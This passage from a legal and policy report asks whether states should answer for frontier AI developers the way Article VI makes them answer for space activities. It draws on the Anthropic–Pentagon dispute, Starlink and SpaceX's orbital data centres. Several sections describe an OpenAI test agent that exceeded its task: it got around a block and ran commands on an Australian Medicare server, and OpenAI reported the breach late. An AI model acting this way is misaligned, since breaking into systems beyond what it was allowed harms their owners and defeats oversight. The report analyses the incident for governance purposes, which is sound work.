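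|---|---|---|
| Who could stop the service | SpaceX, by changing a software rule | The Department. Anthropic could only change or withhold later models |
| Who had a contract | The Pentagon paid SpaceX, and Ukraine used the service | The Department, directly and through its contractors |
| Limits on military use | Disputed, under a secret contract | Two prohibitions that both sides knew about |
| Substitutes | No comparable network | Other developers' models, after a transition |
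| Speed of the effect | Immediate, even for drones in flight | Probably months, since the installed model keeps working |

Anthropic had much less power over soldiers using Claude than SpaceX had over Ukrainian drone crews. It could bargain before handing over a model, but it could not see what anyone was doing with Claude or intervene in a battle, so it could not make the sort of choice Musk made about Crimea.

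The difference is that the Department ran Claude on networks that Anthropic cannot reach. An army that used the ordinary commercial service over the internet could lose access as suddenly as Ukraine did. The Department avoided that danger, much as it could avoid depending on a satellite company by operating its own satellites.

The availability of substitutes matters just as much. Hegseth could threaten to drop Anthropic because other developers were willing to sell to him, while there was no ready replacement for SpaceX. Replacing Claude still had drawbacks. The National Law Review reports that Anthropic was the first frontier AI developer to deploy its models on classified networks, and Hegseth said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". Trade associations told the district court that contractors were having to re-engineer products built with Claude.

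The dispute with Anthropic is also much better documented than the one over Ukraine. Nobody could establish who had ordered the slowdown in Ukraine, but Trump and Hegseth announced their measures against Anthropic on social media, and the Department then had to publish its reasoning and e-mails because of the lawsuits.

International law settled neither dispute. In Anthropic's case, no foreign government had a claim, and the judges applied US procurement law and the Constitution.

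### Who should decide on military use

Voters can replace a president, and Congress can change the law that binds the armed forces, but the public has no comparable power over Amodei or Musk. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in court, argued more carefully that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of something a mission depends on (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

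On the other hand, a company does not normally have to sell a product for a use it considers dangerous, and its engineers may know better than the buyer where the product fails. Limiting the military to "lawful" uses is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the executive first decides what the law allows, often in secret. Nor was all military opinion on Hegseth's side, since former service secretaries and retired senior officers supported Anthropic in court.

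These positions conflict less than the rhetoric suggests. Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions, and Lin accepted that the Department may choose another supplier. A company can state its limits before the sale, and the government can then buy elsewhere. Anthropic's two prohibitions fit that arrangement. Slowing a service without warning after an army has come to depend on it does not, and neither does punishing a company for refusing.

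The arrangement works only while the government can buy from another developer. If every leading developer insisted on the same two limits, the companies would in effect be setting American policy on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Congress could prevent that by legislating on both subjects, which would also address Anthropic's complaint that surveillance law is out of date.

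## What international law now requires of states over AI developers, and what an Article VI rule would add

American courts decided the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon because it was between a company and its own government. When an AI developer harms another country, that country's government may want to hold the developer's home state responsible, but no treaty gives it a rule like Article VI to rely on.

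The closest equivalent to Article VI for AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024. Its parties must address the risks that private companies' AI creates for human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they have wide discretion over how. The convention does not treat a company's conduct as the state's own, and the United States has signed but not ratified it. A foreign government therefore has to rely on the general rules of state responsibility. Those rules offer little, as a breach of an Australian government website in 2026 shows.

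### The breach of the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal OpenAI test. An agent is an AI model that can take actions, such as running code or using websites, without a person approving each step. This one lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

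The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the server of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, by sending them through the public reporting page. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or other personal information.

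OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs, but did not tell Australia until 10 September. It then e-mailed an address meant for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message until the next day. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the e-mail. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's message, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

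Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said Australia had conveyed its "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). There is no public sign that Australia made a claim against the United States. Albanese's deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports. His description was probably fair, but a minor impact would weaken a legal claim because the rules on preventing cross-border harm mostly concern serious harm.

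### Attribution of the breach

Under the general rules, the breach was not an act of the United States. OpenAI is not a state organ and does not exercise governmental powers, and there is no evidence that an American official directed the test. OpenAI itself did not intend what the agent did. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* likewise concludes that the actions of AI agents are not directly attributable to a state.

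The answer changes if a government runs the model. If an official at an American health agency had sent the same agent to look for the data, the official would have been acting as an organ of the United States. The United States would probably be responsible even though the official never wanted a break-in, since a state answers for its officials even when they exceed their authority. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* adds that a state may be responsible before it uses a military system, if it fails to ensure during development or purchase that the system complies with international law.

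### How far due diligence reaches

In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice held that a state may not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. This is the broadest statement of due diligence, but it applies only if the state knew of the activity, or is taken to have known. The activity must also infringe another state's rights, not just its interests.

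Governments disagree about whether this rule binds them in cyberspace. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 study by experts invited by NATO's cyber defence centre, treats it as binding. But the manual applies it only to operations with serious adverse consequences, and most of its experts did not think that a state had to monitor its networks for attacks. King Stubb & Kasiva's *Cyber Operations, Artificial Intelligence and the Law of State Responsibility* applies the manual's principle to AI.

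In 2021 the US government told the UN that it had not found enough state practice to support a general duty of due diligence in this area. Australia said that a state should take reasonable steps to stop a wrongful act coming from its territory if it knows about the act and is able to stop it. Even Australia's version would not cover an intrusion that the US government learned about only after it was over.

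Schmid and Erceiş (2023), in *The Attribution of Omissions*, compared states' reports on how international law applies in cyberspace and found that attributing a failure to act is much more straightforward than states seem to realize. If a legislature or regulator fails to do something the law requires, the failure is the state's own, and nobody has to attribute a hacker's conduct to the state. Establishing that the law required the state to act is the difficult part.

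The International Court of Justice gave a much more demanding account of due diligence in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The Court said that a state must have laws, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement to control activities that risk significant harm to the environment. These must regulate private operators as well as public ones. The more likely and serious the harm, the more a state has to do, and a richer state has to do more than a poorer one. A state may not disregard plausible signs of a risk, or put off cost-effective measures because the science is uncertain.

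The Court also said that a state may be responsible if it does not take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit private actors' emissions (passage reproduced in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, 2025). Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* notes that the Court found a similar duty in the Paris Agreement. Neither duty makes companies' emissions the state's own acts.

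Advisory opinions are not binding, and this one concerns the environment. It applies directly to AI developers only for things like the emissions from their data centres. A lawyer could still argue that the environmental duty is one instance of a wider duty to prevent serious harm across borders. The Court traced the duty to the *Trail Smelter* arbitration of 1941, which was about fumes drifting from Canada into the United States, but also to *Corfu Channel*, which did not involve pollution. The argument is reasonable, but it goes further than the Court did.

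Human rights law may also oblige states to regulate AI developers. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states already have an international obligation to regulate AI, but that private companies have no duty under human rights law to take precautions against AI as an existential threat. A duty to protect life would be relevant to a catastrophic accident, but it has little to do with aggregate health statistics. How far states owe such duties to people in other countries is also disputed.

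### What Australia could claim today

Australia's best argument would be that the United States breached a duty of due diligence by leaving OpenAI's tests unregulated. The claim would probably fail because the United States does not accept that it has such a duty, the harm was minor, and there is no evidence that American officials knew of the breach before Australia did. The Medicare test and the breach also came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The United States could therefore plausibly say that in June it had not expected a research agent to hack a foreign government.

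That defence gets weaker with each incident. Just Security notes that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, whereas an agent's actions may be unpredictable. But OpenAI has now told more than 100 organizations about security incidents involving its agents. A state can foresee that some agents will break into servers, even if nobody can predict which server will be next, and it can regulate on that basis.

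Australia's complaint about the late warning has no clear legal basis either. The climate opinion treats notifying and consulting other states as part of due diligence, but again only for environmental harm. The nearest duty in American law was in California's SB 53, which requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These are mostly incidents involving death, injury or a heightened risk of catastrophe, so the Medicare breach probably did not qualify. Even if it did, the developer would have had to notify California, not Australia.

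Taking legal action against OpenAI directly is also difficult. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, but the Australian Federal Police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime, so that conclusion is untested. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* notes that Australian law prohibits computer intrusions. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent, and no court has decided how to establish it when an autonomous program causes the intrusion, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

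Australia is responding through domestic law. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, and it plans a bill in 2027 to create a safety regulator able to impose significant penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches and acknowledged that reporting was currently at their discretion, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Albanese said that reporting would be mandatory, but the review recommended only that the government "consider" it, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

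### The same breach under a rule like Article VI

Suppose Australia and the United States had both joined a treaty that repeated Article VI with "frontier AI" in place of "outer space". On the traditional reading, the agent's break-in would be an act of the United States, even though no official knew about it.

Australia would still have to show a breach of international law, which depends on whether an American agency could lawfully have done the same thing. International law has no general ban on spying, and governments disagree about whether entering another government's computers without damaging them violates its sovereignty. The test file helps Australia slightly, because the agent changed something on the server, but it is a weak basis for a claim. The United States could accept that the break-in was its own act and still deny that it was unlawful.

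The second sentence of the rule would be more useful. It would require the United States to authorize OpenAI's activity and supervise it continually, but the United States has no licensing system for training or testing frontier models. OpenAI found the breach by reviewing its own records two months later. The United States would violate the rule by failing to authorize and supervise the activity, so Australia would not have to show that the harm was serious or that reading the files was unlawful. The claim would also work under the narrow reading, which keeps the duty to supervise. Under the due diligence reading, the lack of any authorization system would be strong evidence that the United States had not taken reasonable steps.

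Copying Article VI alone would leave a gap, though, because the rules that companies must follow are in the rest of the Outer Space Treaty. An AI treaty would need its own rules, and the obvious one here is that a model must not enter a computer system in another state without permission. Attribution would then become valuable, because Australia could prove a breach without first winning the argument about sovereignty.

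### Drafting the rule

Article VI and the provisions around it suggest five parts for an AI rule. The wording in the table is only illustrative.

| Part | Possible wording | Nearest existing duty |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A state answers for the training, testing and operation of frontier models by companies under its jurisdiction as if it had acted itself. | None. The general rules require a link such as official instructions. |
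| Authorization | A company needs the state's permission to train a model above an agreed amount of computing power, to connect it to the internet, or to release it. | Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when a model reaches a computing threshold, but does not need approval. |
| Continuing supervision | The state inspects the company's tests, can stop them, and promptly warns any state that an incident affects. | The European Commission can evaluate models and restrict them. New York will require incident reports. |
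| Register | The state records each authorized model and the company that answers for it. | The EU AI Act provides for a public list of models with systemic risk. |
| Liability | The state pays for serious damage abroad without proof of fault and may recover the money from the company. | None between states. |

The attribution wording refers to jurisdiction because Article VI does not define "national activities", which has caused decades of argument. It would still leave hard cases, such as Tran's (2026) example in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, both the company's state and the developer's state could have jurisdiction over part of what went wrong. The drafters would have to decide whether both states were responsible or only the deploying company's.

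Authorization has to come before release. OpenAI never released the Medicare agent, so a rule that required permission only for release would have missed it. The EU AI Act has much the same gap, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A rule that required permission only for training might miss it too, if officials approved the training run without asking what the model would be connected to. The draft therefore also covers giving a model internet access.

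The European Commission's powers come closest to the supervision an Article VI rule would require. The Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose AI model, test the model, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. These powers depend on the developer wanting to do business in Europe, whereas a home state also has authority over the company's staff and computers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but to New York rather than to the country where the incident happened.

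The US government's arrangement is weaker. According to the Associated Press, six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 that covers internal controls and outside auditors. The auditors might well find problems, but a state could not satisfy a duty of continuing supervision by relying on promises it has no power to enforce.

A register of models in Washington would have done little for Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, because it would not have shown whose agent was on the agency's server. States can track a satellite and look up its owner. To do the same for an AI agent, they would have to require each agent to carry an identifier that website owners could read, and a misbehaving agent might not show it.

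Lawyers have done most of their drafting on liability, although they have usually placed it on companies. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a Future of Life Institute model bill for American state legislatures, would treat frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity and make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It would not make any government pay, and it would not cover harm as small as the Medicare breach.

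Tran draws lessons on cross-border liability from nuclear power, vaccine injuries, finance and pollution. In nuclear power, private insurers cover part of the risk and the state often covers losses beyond that. Tran doubts that this arrangement would transfer easily to AI, because it is harder to justify spending public money to insure private companies whose products, unlike vaccines, do not clearly provide a public good. Tran is also pessimistic about a binding agreement while states treat AI as an arms race, and so does not propose a specific institution.

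A liability rule would also need its own definition of damage. The Liability Convention's definition would not clearly cover Australia's losses, which were mostly the cost of investigating the breach and replacing an old website. An AI treaty could list the reasonable costs of investigation and repair as damage, which would avoid the kind of argument Canada had to make over Cosmos 954.

### Earlier proposals

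No published proposal seems to apply Article VI to AI developers in general. Most writing on space law and AI is about AI used in space. The International Institute of Space Law's *International Recommendations for AI Regulation in Space* (2024) examines how the Outer Space Treaty and the Liability Convention apply to AI there. *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space* comes closer to such a proposal because it discusses the responsibility of the state where the software developer is based, relying on the traditional reading of Article VI. But the conduct still has to be a space activity. The developer's state might be responsible if an AI model steered one satellite into another, but Article VI would not apply if the same model broke into a hospital's computers.

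Proposals for AI treaties have borrowed from other fields. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organization that would inspect each country's regulation of civilian AI, much as international bodies audit countries' aviation safety, and certify the countries that met international standards. Other states would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries or to export specialized AI chips to them.

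Under Trager's certification proposal, a country with poor regulation could lose its certificate and its trade, but it would not have to answer for a particular company's accident. Under Article VI, an injured state can bring a claim about that accident, but no international body checks beforehand whether supervision is adequate. Certification would probably prevent more accidents than Article VI if inspectors were competent. However, it would give Australia no claim over the Medicare breach, and it would need a large group of states willing to restrict trade with one another. States have not set up an organization to certify countries.

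A later proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), draws on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. States would promise not to develop AI systems above one limit on computing power and to regulate those above a second, lower limit. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also relies on nuclear precedents. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists other proposals, including a framework convention and a multinational consortium to develop advanced AI, and recommends a conditional AI safety treaty.

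*Treaty-Following AI* suggests designing the agents a state deploys to follow the treaties it has agreed to. If this worked, a state could require the same design before authorizing private agents. Preventing an agent from entering a foreign server without permission would be better than claiming compensation afterwards, but it would be risky to assume that this safeguard would always work, since the agent that the Medicare portal blocked found a way around the block.

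Governments have agreed to much less. According to Just Security, the UN has announced a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. These may help states understand the risks, but they do not make any state responsible for what a company does.

### Objections to an Article VI rule for AI

Many governments would not accept open-ended responsibility for their AI companies. Unlike private spaceflight in the 1960s, frontier AI is already a large industry, and much of it is American, so the United States would face many of the claims. The best reason for the United States to accept the rule is that it would bind China too, giving the United States a claim if a Chinese developer's agent broke into an American system.

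Attribution might also draw governments into disputes that companies could settle themselves. OpenAI notified more than 100 organizations, and foreign governments could complain to Washington about the harm to those based in their countries. A state injured by a wrongful act may sometimes suspend obligations it owes to the responsible state, so a company's accident could disrupt relations between allies. The U.S. government might also want to control what the company disclosed, since each admission could be evidence against the United States.

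The danger is greater between rival states. *The Illusion of Sovereignty* (Andreichyn and Demediuk, 2026) proposes that states treat any destructive, state-sponsored cyber operation as an armed attack, judged by its intent and cumulative effect. If the law also attributed every private AI agent's conduct to its home state, a company's accident could look like an attack by that state. An investigation might later show that nobody intended the harm, but a government that believes it is under attack may not wait for the findings.

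A state can reduce both risks by supervising its companies well, and attribution is largely meant to give it a reason to do so. It is less clear that governments would accept those risks. They could instead agree to authorize and supervise their developers and to warn each other about incidents, without accepting the companies' conduct as their own, and reserve attribution or liability for very serious harm.

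The narrower rule would have dealt with most of what Australia complained about. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach to the US government within 72 hours of documenting it, and the US government to pass the report on to Australia within another 72 hours, Australia would have known by about 18 August, more than three weeks before the e-mail arrived.

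## Where the space-law precedent fails for frontier AI developers

Article VI makes governments responsible for space activities that they can usually see and identify. A rocket is hard to launch in secret, and the satellite it carries remains one object with one entry in a register. An AI model can run in an ordinary-looking building and exist in thousands of copies, so a rule like Article VI would be harder to apply to AI. The added difficulty depends largely on whether the developer keeps the model on computers it controls.

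### Launches and data centres

Other governments can detect a rocket launch, and the FAA can refuse permission beforehand. But a company trains a frontier model by running chips in a data centre for weeks or months, and someone looking at the building cannot tell whether the chips are training a model, answering customers' questions or doing unrelated work.

But a data centre big enough to train a frontier model is hard to hide. The largest use hundreds of megawatts, as much as a city, so they need power lines, cooling equipment and usually permission to build. Americans have noticed them, and in the 2026 midterms voters approved dozens of proposals to restrict them, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites*.

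Governments could also use data centre operators as intermediaries between themselves and AI developers. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, notes an earlier proposal to do this. It seems workable because operators know who rents their chips and for how long. A government could require operators to report any customer who rents enough chips to train a frontier model, much as banks report large transactions.

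Computing clusters are the closest thing AI has to a launch site, but they are a less reliable point of control. Companies are building thousands of data centres in the United States, and the size of a cluster shows only what someone could train there. A developer might split training between several sites or train an equally capable model with less computing power. A reporting threshold that catches every dangerous model today could miss some in a few years.

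Monitoring large clusters also does little about what happens after training. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal only needed to run a model, which takes far less computing power than training one. A government that had approved the training run would have learned nothing about the break-in from the cluster's electricity use.

### Copies and published weights

Unlike a satellite, model weights are files that can be in many places at once. A developer copies them whenever it needs more computers to serve its customers, and a thief who obtains one copy has the whole model. A register can therefore record that a model exists and who made it, but it cannot reliably show where every copy is.

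This matters less while the developer keeps the weights to itself, because it can still cut customers off, much as SpaceX can. A government can then supervise the model by supervising the developer, and can order the developer to stop.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to keep private satellites under continuing supervision, but a state cannot supervise an AI model this way once its weights are published. Anyone can download the weights, retrain the model to accept requests it used to refuse, and run it on their own hardware. The developer cannot recall the copies, so a state order to the developer would not stop people using them.

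Space law does cover objects that nobody controls. The Soviet Union could not steer Cosmos 954 away from Canada, but it was still the launching state and it paid. A government could treat the publication of a model's weights like a launch, as its last chance to refuse permission, and accept liability for any damage that follows. It could also supervise the companies that host published models for others, because the most capable models need expensive hardware.

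Published model weights are only partly comparable to a satellite out of control. A satellite falls once and mostly burns up, while weights do not wear out, and more people can run them as hardware gets cheaper. A state that accepted liability for every later misuse would have to pay for harm caused by people it could not identify, in an amount it could not estimate. Most governments would rather ban publication or stay out of the treaty.

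A ban on publication would hinder outside researchers, who can study a published model much more closely than one they can reach only through a developer's website. Publication also protects users from the developer. An army with its own copy of a model could not lose access to it the way Ukraine's drones lost their connection in October 2026. A treaty could therefore require authorization for published models and perhaps impose some limited liability, but no wording could make continuing supervision of them work.

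### Trained in one state and used in another

Suppose an American developer trains a model in Texas and runs it on rented servers in Norway. A customer in Kenya uses it as an agent, and the agent hacks into a bank in Brazil. Brazil could complain to the United States, where the developer is based, to Norway, where the servers are, or to Kenya, where the customer gave the instructions.

International law gives more than one of these states power to act. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* explains that a state can claim jurisdiction over a data centre on its territory, or over one abroad that is operated by a company of its nationality. If an American company operated the Norwegian data centre, both Norway and the United States could regulate it. The paper also cautions that a government with jurisdiction over a data centre does not necessarily control the equipment or the data.

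Several states can also be responsible for one satellite, and an AI treaty could borrow the Liability Convention's rule for sharing the cost of damage among launching states. Under such a rule, Brazil could claim full compensation from the United States, which could then seek a contribution from Norway or Kenya.

That would spare Brazil an argument over jurisdiction, but it might be unfair to Norway. A state that hosts a launch knows about it beforehand and can demand an indemnity, but Norway might not know which models its data centres were running that day. A fairer rule would make the developer's home state answer first for a model the developer runs itself, and hold the host state responsible only if it ignored a warning. If the developer has published the model's weights, its home state might have no more control over the model than Brazil did.

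### Tracing the harm

Canada could show that the radioactive fragments on its territory came from Cosmos 954, but harm involving AI often has several causes. For example, a developer trains a model, another company adapts it, and a criminal gets its help with malicious software. A hospital that has put off its security updates then loses its records when the criminal uses that software against it. The criminal might have been able to carry out the same attack without the model.

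Harm is easier to trace when an AI agent acts by itself. OpenAI's own records connected its agent to the Medicare server, with no customer or criminal as an intermediary. Damage in space can also be hard to trace, because a piece of debris a few millimetres across can disable a spacecraft without anyone finding out whose it was.

A treaty could make a state liable without proof of fault when a developer's own agent enters a foreign computer, but liable only for a lack of due diligence when a person uses a model's advice to do harm. The stricter rule would leave out much of what people fear from AI, including help with weapons, but a state could at least tell in advance what it was accepting. Even claims about agents would depend on records the developer keeps, which are weaker evidence than satellite fragments.

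### What supervisors can find out

Governments can check where SpaceX's satellites are without relying on the company. US Space Command and China both track them, which is how the two governments could argue about Starlink-1095. An outsider, however, cannot track what an AI model is doing inside a developer's building.

Officials can test a model more thoroughly than they can test a satellite in orbit. They can give it the same task a thousand times and compare the results with and without its safeguards. The Pentagon already tests Claude Gov, and the European Commission can test general-purpose models. Such tests can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but not that it never will, because it may behave differently with an unfamiliar task, a new tool or an internet connection.

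Pre-release testing misses systems like the Medicare agent. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public product, so a government test of that product would have examined a different system.

Scale is also a problem, because even a low failure rate can produce many failures. Secure World Foundation's *Comments on SpaceX's Orbital Data Center Application* (2026), filed with the FCC, points out that with a million satellites, a 99 percent success rate in disposing of old ones would still leave up to 10,000 failures. It recommends that regulators assess the risk of the whole system. The same reasoning applies to AI agents. If one run in ten million ended in a break-in, a billion runs would produce 100 break-ins, but a test of a few thousand runs would probably find none.

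An AI supervisor would therefore learn more from a developer's records than from its own tests. It would need the power to make the developer keep those records, the power to search them, and staff who could understand them. Satellite regulators also rely heavily on what companies tell them. The FCC's new application forms use companies' own certifications to separate easy applications from hard ones, according to Mondaq's *Ground Control To Major Reform* (2026). But people outside SpaceX can usually tell when a satellite is in the wrong place, whereas Australia might never have noticed OpenAI's agent.

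### The politics of 1967 and 2026

When the Soviet and American governments made their bargain on state responsibility in 1963, the Soviet Union had no private space companies and the United States had few. There was therefore almost no industry to object, and the bargain at first placed little burden on either government.

An AI treaty would apply immediately to some of the world's most valuable companies, whose home governments want them to win. When the FCC approved SpaceX's plan for AI data centres in orbit, its chairman, Brendan Carr, said that "America is leading the world into the era of super intelligence" and credited President Trump, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026). Officials who see their job this way may be slow to accept liability for these companies or to restrict them.

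Rivalry alone does not rule out an agreement. The Outer Space Treaty was a product of the Cold War, so Tran may be too pessimistic about a binding agreement during an AI arms race. OpenAI and Anthropic have also said they would welcome a duty to report breaches, whereas few private space companies existed in the 1960s to take such a position. China, unlike the Soviet Union, also has private companies that a treaty could bind.

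The difference in cost is harder to overcome. In 1967 governments accepted responsibility for an industry they could still shape before it grew. A government that signed an AI treaty today might face its first claim within months, over a model its companies had already released. This is another reason to expect governments to prefer the narrower duties to authorize and warn, although even those would need the consent of governments that benefit from leaving developers alone.

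### Problems AI would inherit

Article VI makes a company's home state responsible for supervising it, but that state may want the company to do what other states are complaining about. The US government was supposed to supervise Starlink while US officials were reportedly asking SpaceX to turn it on in Iran. The same problem would arise under an AI treaty, even if models were easy to track. A home state could be just as poor a supervisor of a developer whose model its intelligence agencies were using, particularly if they could not easily replace the model.

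Attribution would also do little for a foreign customer who lost access. If an American developer closed a Polish hospital's account overnight, Poland, like Ukraine, would struggle to find an obligation that the closure breached. A treaty could solve much of this problem by requiring notice before a company withdraws a service that lives depend on.

Article VI also doesn't provide a court, so nobody could settle China's dispute with the United States over the two Starlink satellites. An AI treaty could include compulsory arbitration. States are usually reluctant to accept it, but without it a government could deny that an AI agent came from one of its companies.

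These problems are easier to fix than the ones that come from copying weights. A notice period and a tribunal need only political agreement, and an international inspector could check the home state's supervision. Governments could make the same improvements to space law but have not done so in almost sixty years, which is a reason for caution about AI.

### SpaceX's plan for data centres in orbit

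SpaceX is now an AI developer itself, so comparing it with other AI developers is more than an analogy. On 30 January 2026 it applied to the FCC to launch up to a million satellites as data centres. It merged with xAI, Musk's AI company, which develops the Grok models, on 2 February, and the FCC accepted the application for review on 4 February, according to Çelebi's *SpaceX files FCC plans for a million satellite data center network* (2026). In its *Waiver Requests*, SpaceX promised AI computing for "consumers, enterprises, and government users around the world".

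The satellites would draw power from near-constant sunlight and radiate heat into space. They would communicate with each other and with Starlink by laser, and Starlink would carry the traffic to the ground, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). SpaceX asked for orbits between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up.

The application drew more than 1,500 public comments. Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society formally asked the FCC to deny it, citing the risk of collisions and failed disposals among other concerns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, proposed approving the system in stages, starting with a demonstration.

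On 25 November the FCC approved the plan, now called Starmind, with conditions. SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and all of them by 2040, or the authorization lapses. The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for orbits below 600 kilometres, so the company must apply again before going higher. RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX хоче вивести на орбіту мільйон супутників Starmind*, which draws on Ars Technica, adds that the FCC refused to let SpaceX park old satellites in disposal orbits or move them into orbit around the Sun because there was not enough data.

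The approval is narrower than the headlines suggested. TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* says it covers backup radio links, including those for tracking and commanding the satellites in an emergency. The network is also far from operational. In April, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency, warned that removing heat and avoiding collisions would be significant challenges. SpaceX has told investors that it could start deploying the satellites in 2028.

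Other companies have similar plans. Blue Origin has applied to launch 51,600 data centre satellites, Google has proposed launches as early as 2027, and the Chinese company Adaspace is working on the same idea, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026). Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026) reported that Blue Origin was still waiting for approval in late November. Introl, a data centre contractor, writes on its blog that the start-up Starcloud trained a model in orbit in December 2025, which would mean that one AI company has already done this on a small scale.

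### What Article VI would cover

Flying a data centre satellite is plainly an activity in outer space. Running a model on it probably is too, and the case for this is stronger than it is for SpaceX's refusals of Starlink service, because the computing takes place in orbit. Mondaq's *Navigating the challenges of data center growth* follows the traditional reading, which treats activities in outer space as "national activities" for which a state is responsible. The United States would be the appropriate state for SpaceX's data centre satellites, as it is for Starlink.

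State responsibility for what the model does to computers on the ground is less certain. Suppose the Medicare agent had been running on an American satellite. On the traditional reading, the break-in would probably be an act of the United States, even without an AI treaty, because the commands would have come from the satellite and people judge satellite services largely by their effects on the ground. One could argue, however, that only the computing happened in space and that the break-in happened in Australia. Even if the break-in were an American act, Australia would have to prove a breach. On the narrow reading, it could complain only about authorization and supervision.

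That complaint would have some merit. The Office of Space Commerce has acknowledged that computing in orbit falls outside the existing licensing system, and its proposed certificate is voluntary. The FCC has authorized the satellites' radio links, and the conditions reported so far concern radio, debris and deadlines. The United States could reply that permission to operate a data centre implies permission to compute. That is a reasonable answer on authorization, but it doesn't identify anyone who would supervise the models.

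The FCC is not well placed to regulate AI models. Its power over satellites comes from its authority over radio, and SpaceX told it that the number of Starmind satellites transmitting by radio at any time would normally be "zero". The leaders of the House Science Committee already think the FCC exceeds its authority when it regulates safety in space. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr answered that the agency may regulate debris to protect communications equipment in space, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Carr Defends Satellite Licensing Order* (2026). It would be much harder for the FCC to justify regulating AI models on the grounds that the satellites running them carry a backup radio.

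The FCC has also been moving responsibility away from itself. In 2025 it proposed to exempt space operations from environmental review on the grounds that they take place entirely outside US jurisdiction, according to Morgan Lewis' *For orbital data centers NEPA could be the next frontier* (2026). RBC-Ukraine reports that the Starmind decision relied on a policy, adopted in October, that space activities take place outside US territory. Orbit is outside US territory, but Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty gives the United States jurisdiction over the satellites it registers. The United States cannot consistently deny that jurisdiction when other states ask it to supervise those satellites.

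An American court can order SpaceX to hand over records or shut down a model running in orbit, and the people who would have to obey are on the ground. The lawyer Vishal Sharma therefore exaggerates, at least for SpaceX, when he warns in JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) of processors "beyond the reach of any democratic audit or subpoena". He reasons that no regulator can board a satellite. Sharma also says that Article VI makes the launching state the supervisor, but the article refers only to "the appropriate State Party".

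His worry is more justified for other countries. Irish police can enter a data centre in Ireland, whoever owns it, but they have no such power over an American satellite passing overhead. *In orbit* (Lupi and de Sá e Frade, 2026) explains that the state of registry has the first claim to regulate, although EU rules on data and AI may also apply. *On-Orbit Data Processing*, an article in Air and Space Law, likewise finds that privacy rules may apply in orbit but are hard to enforce there. *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost*, an opinion piece in Bloomberg Law, proposes treating the state of registry like the state whose flag a ship flies. This would make it clearer which law applied, but foreign governments would depend even more on the United States to supervise American AI companies.

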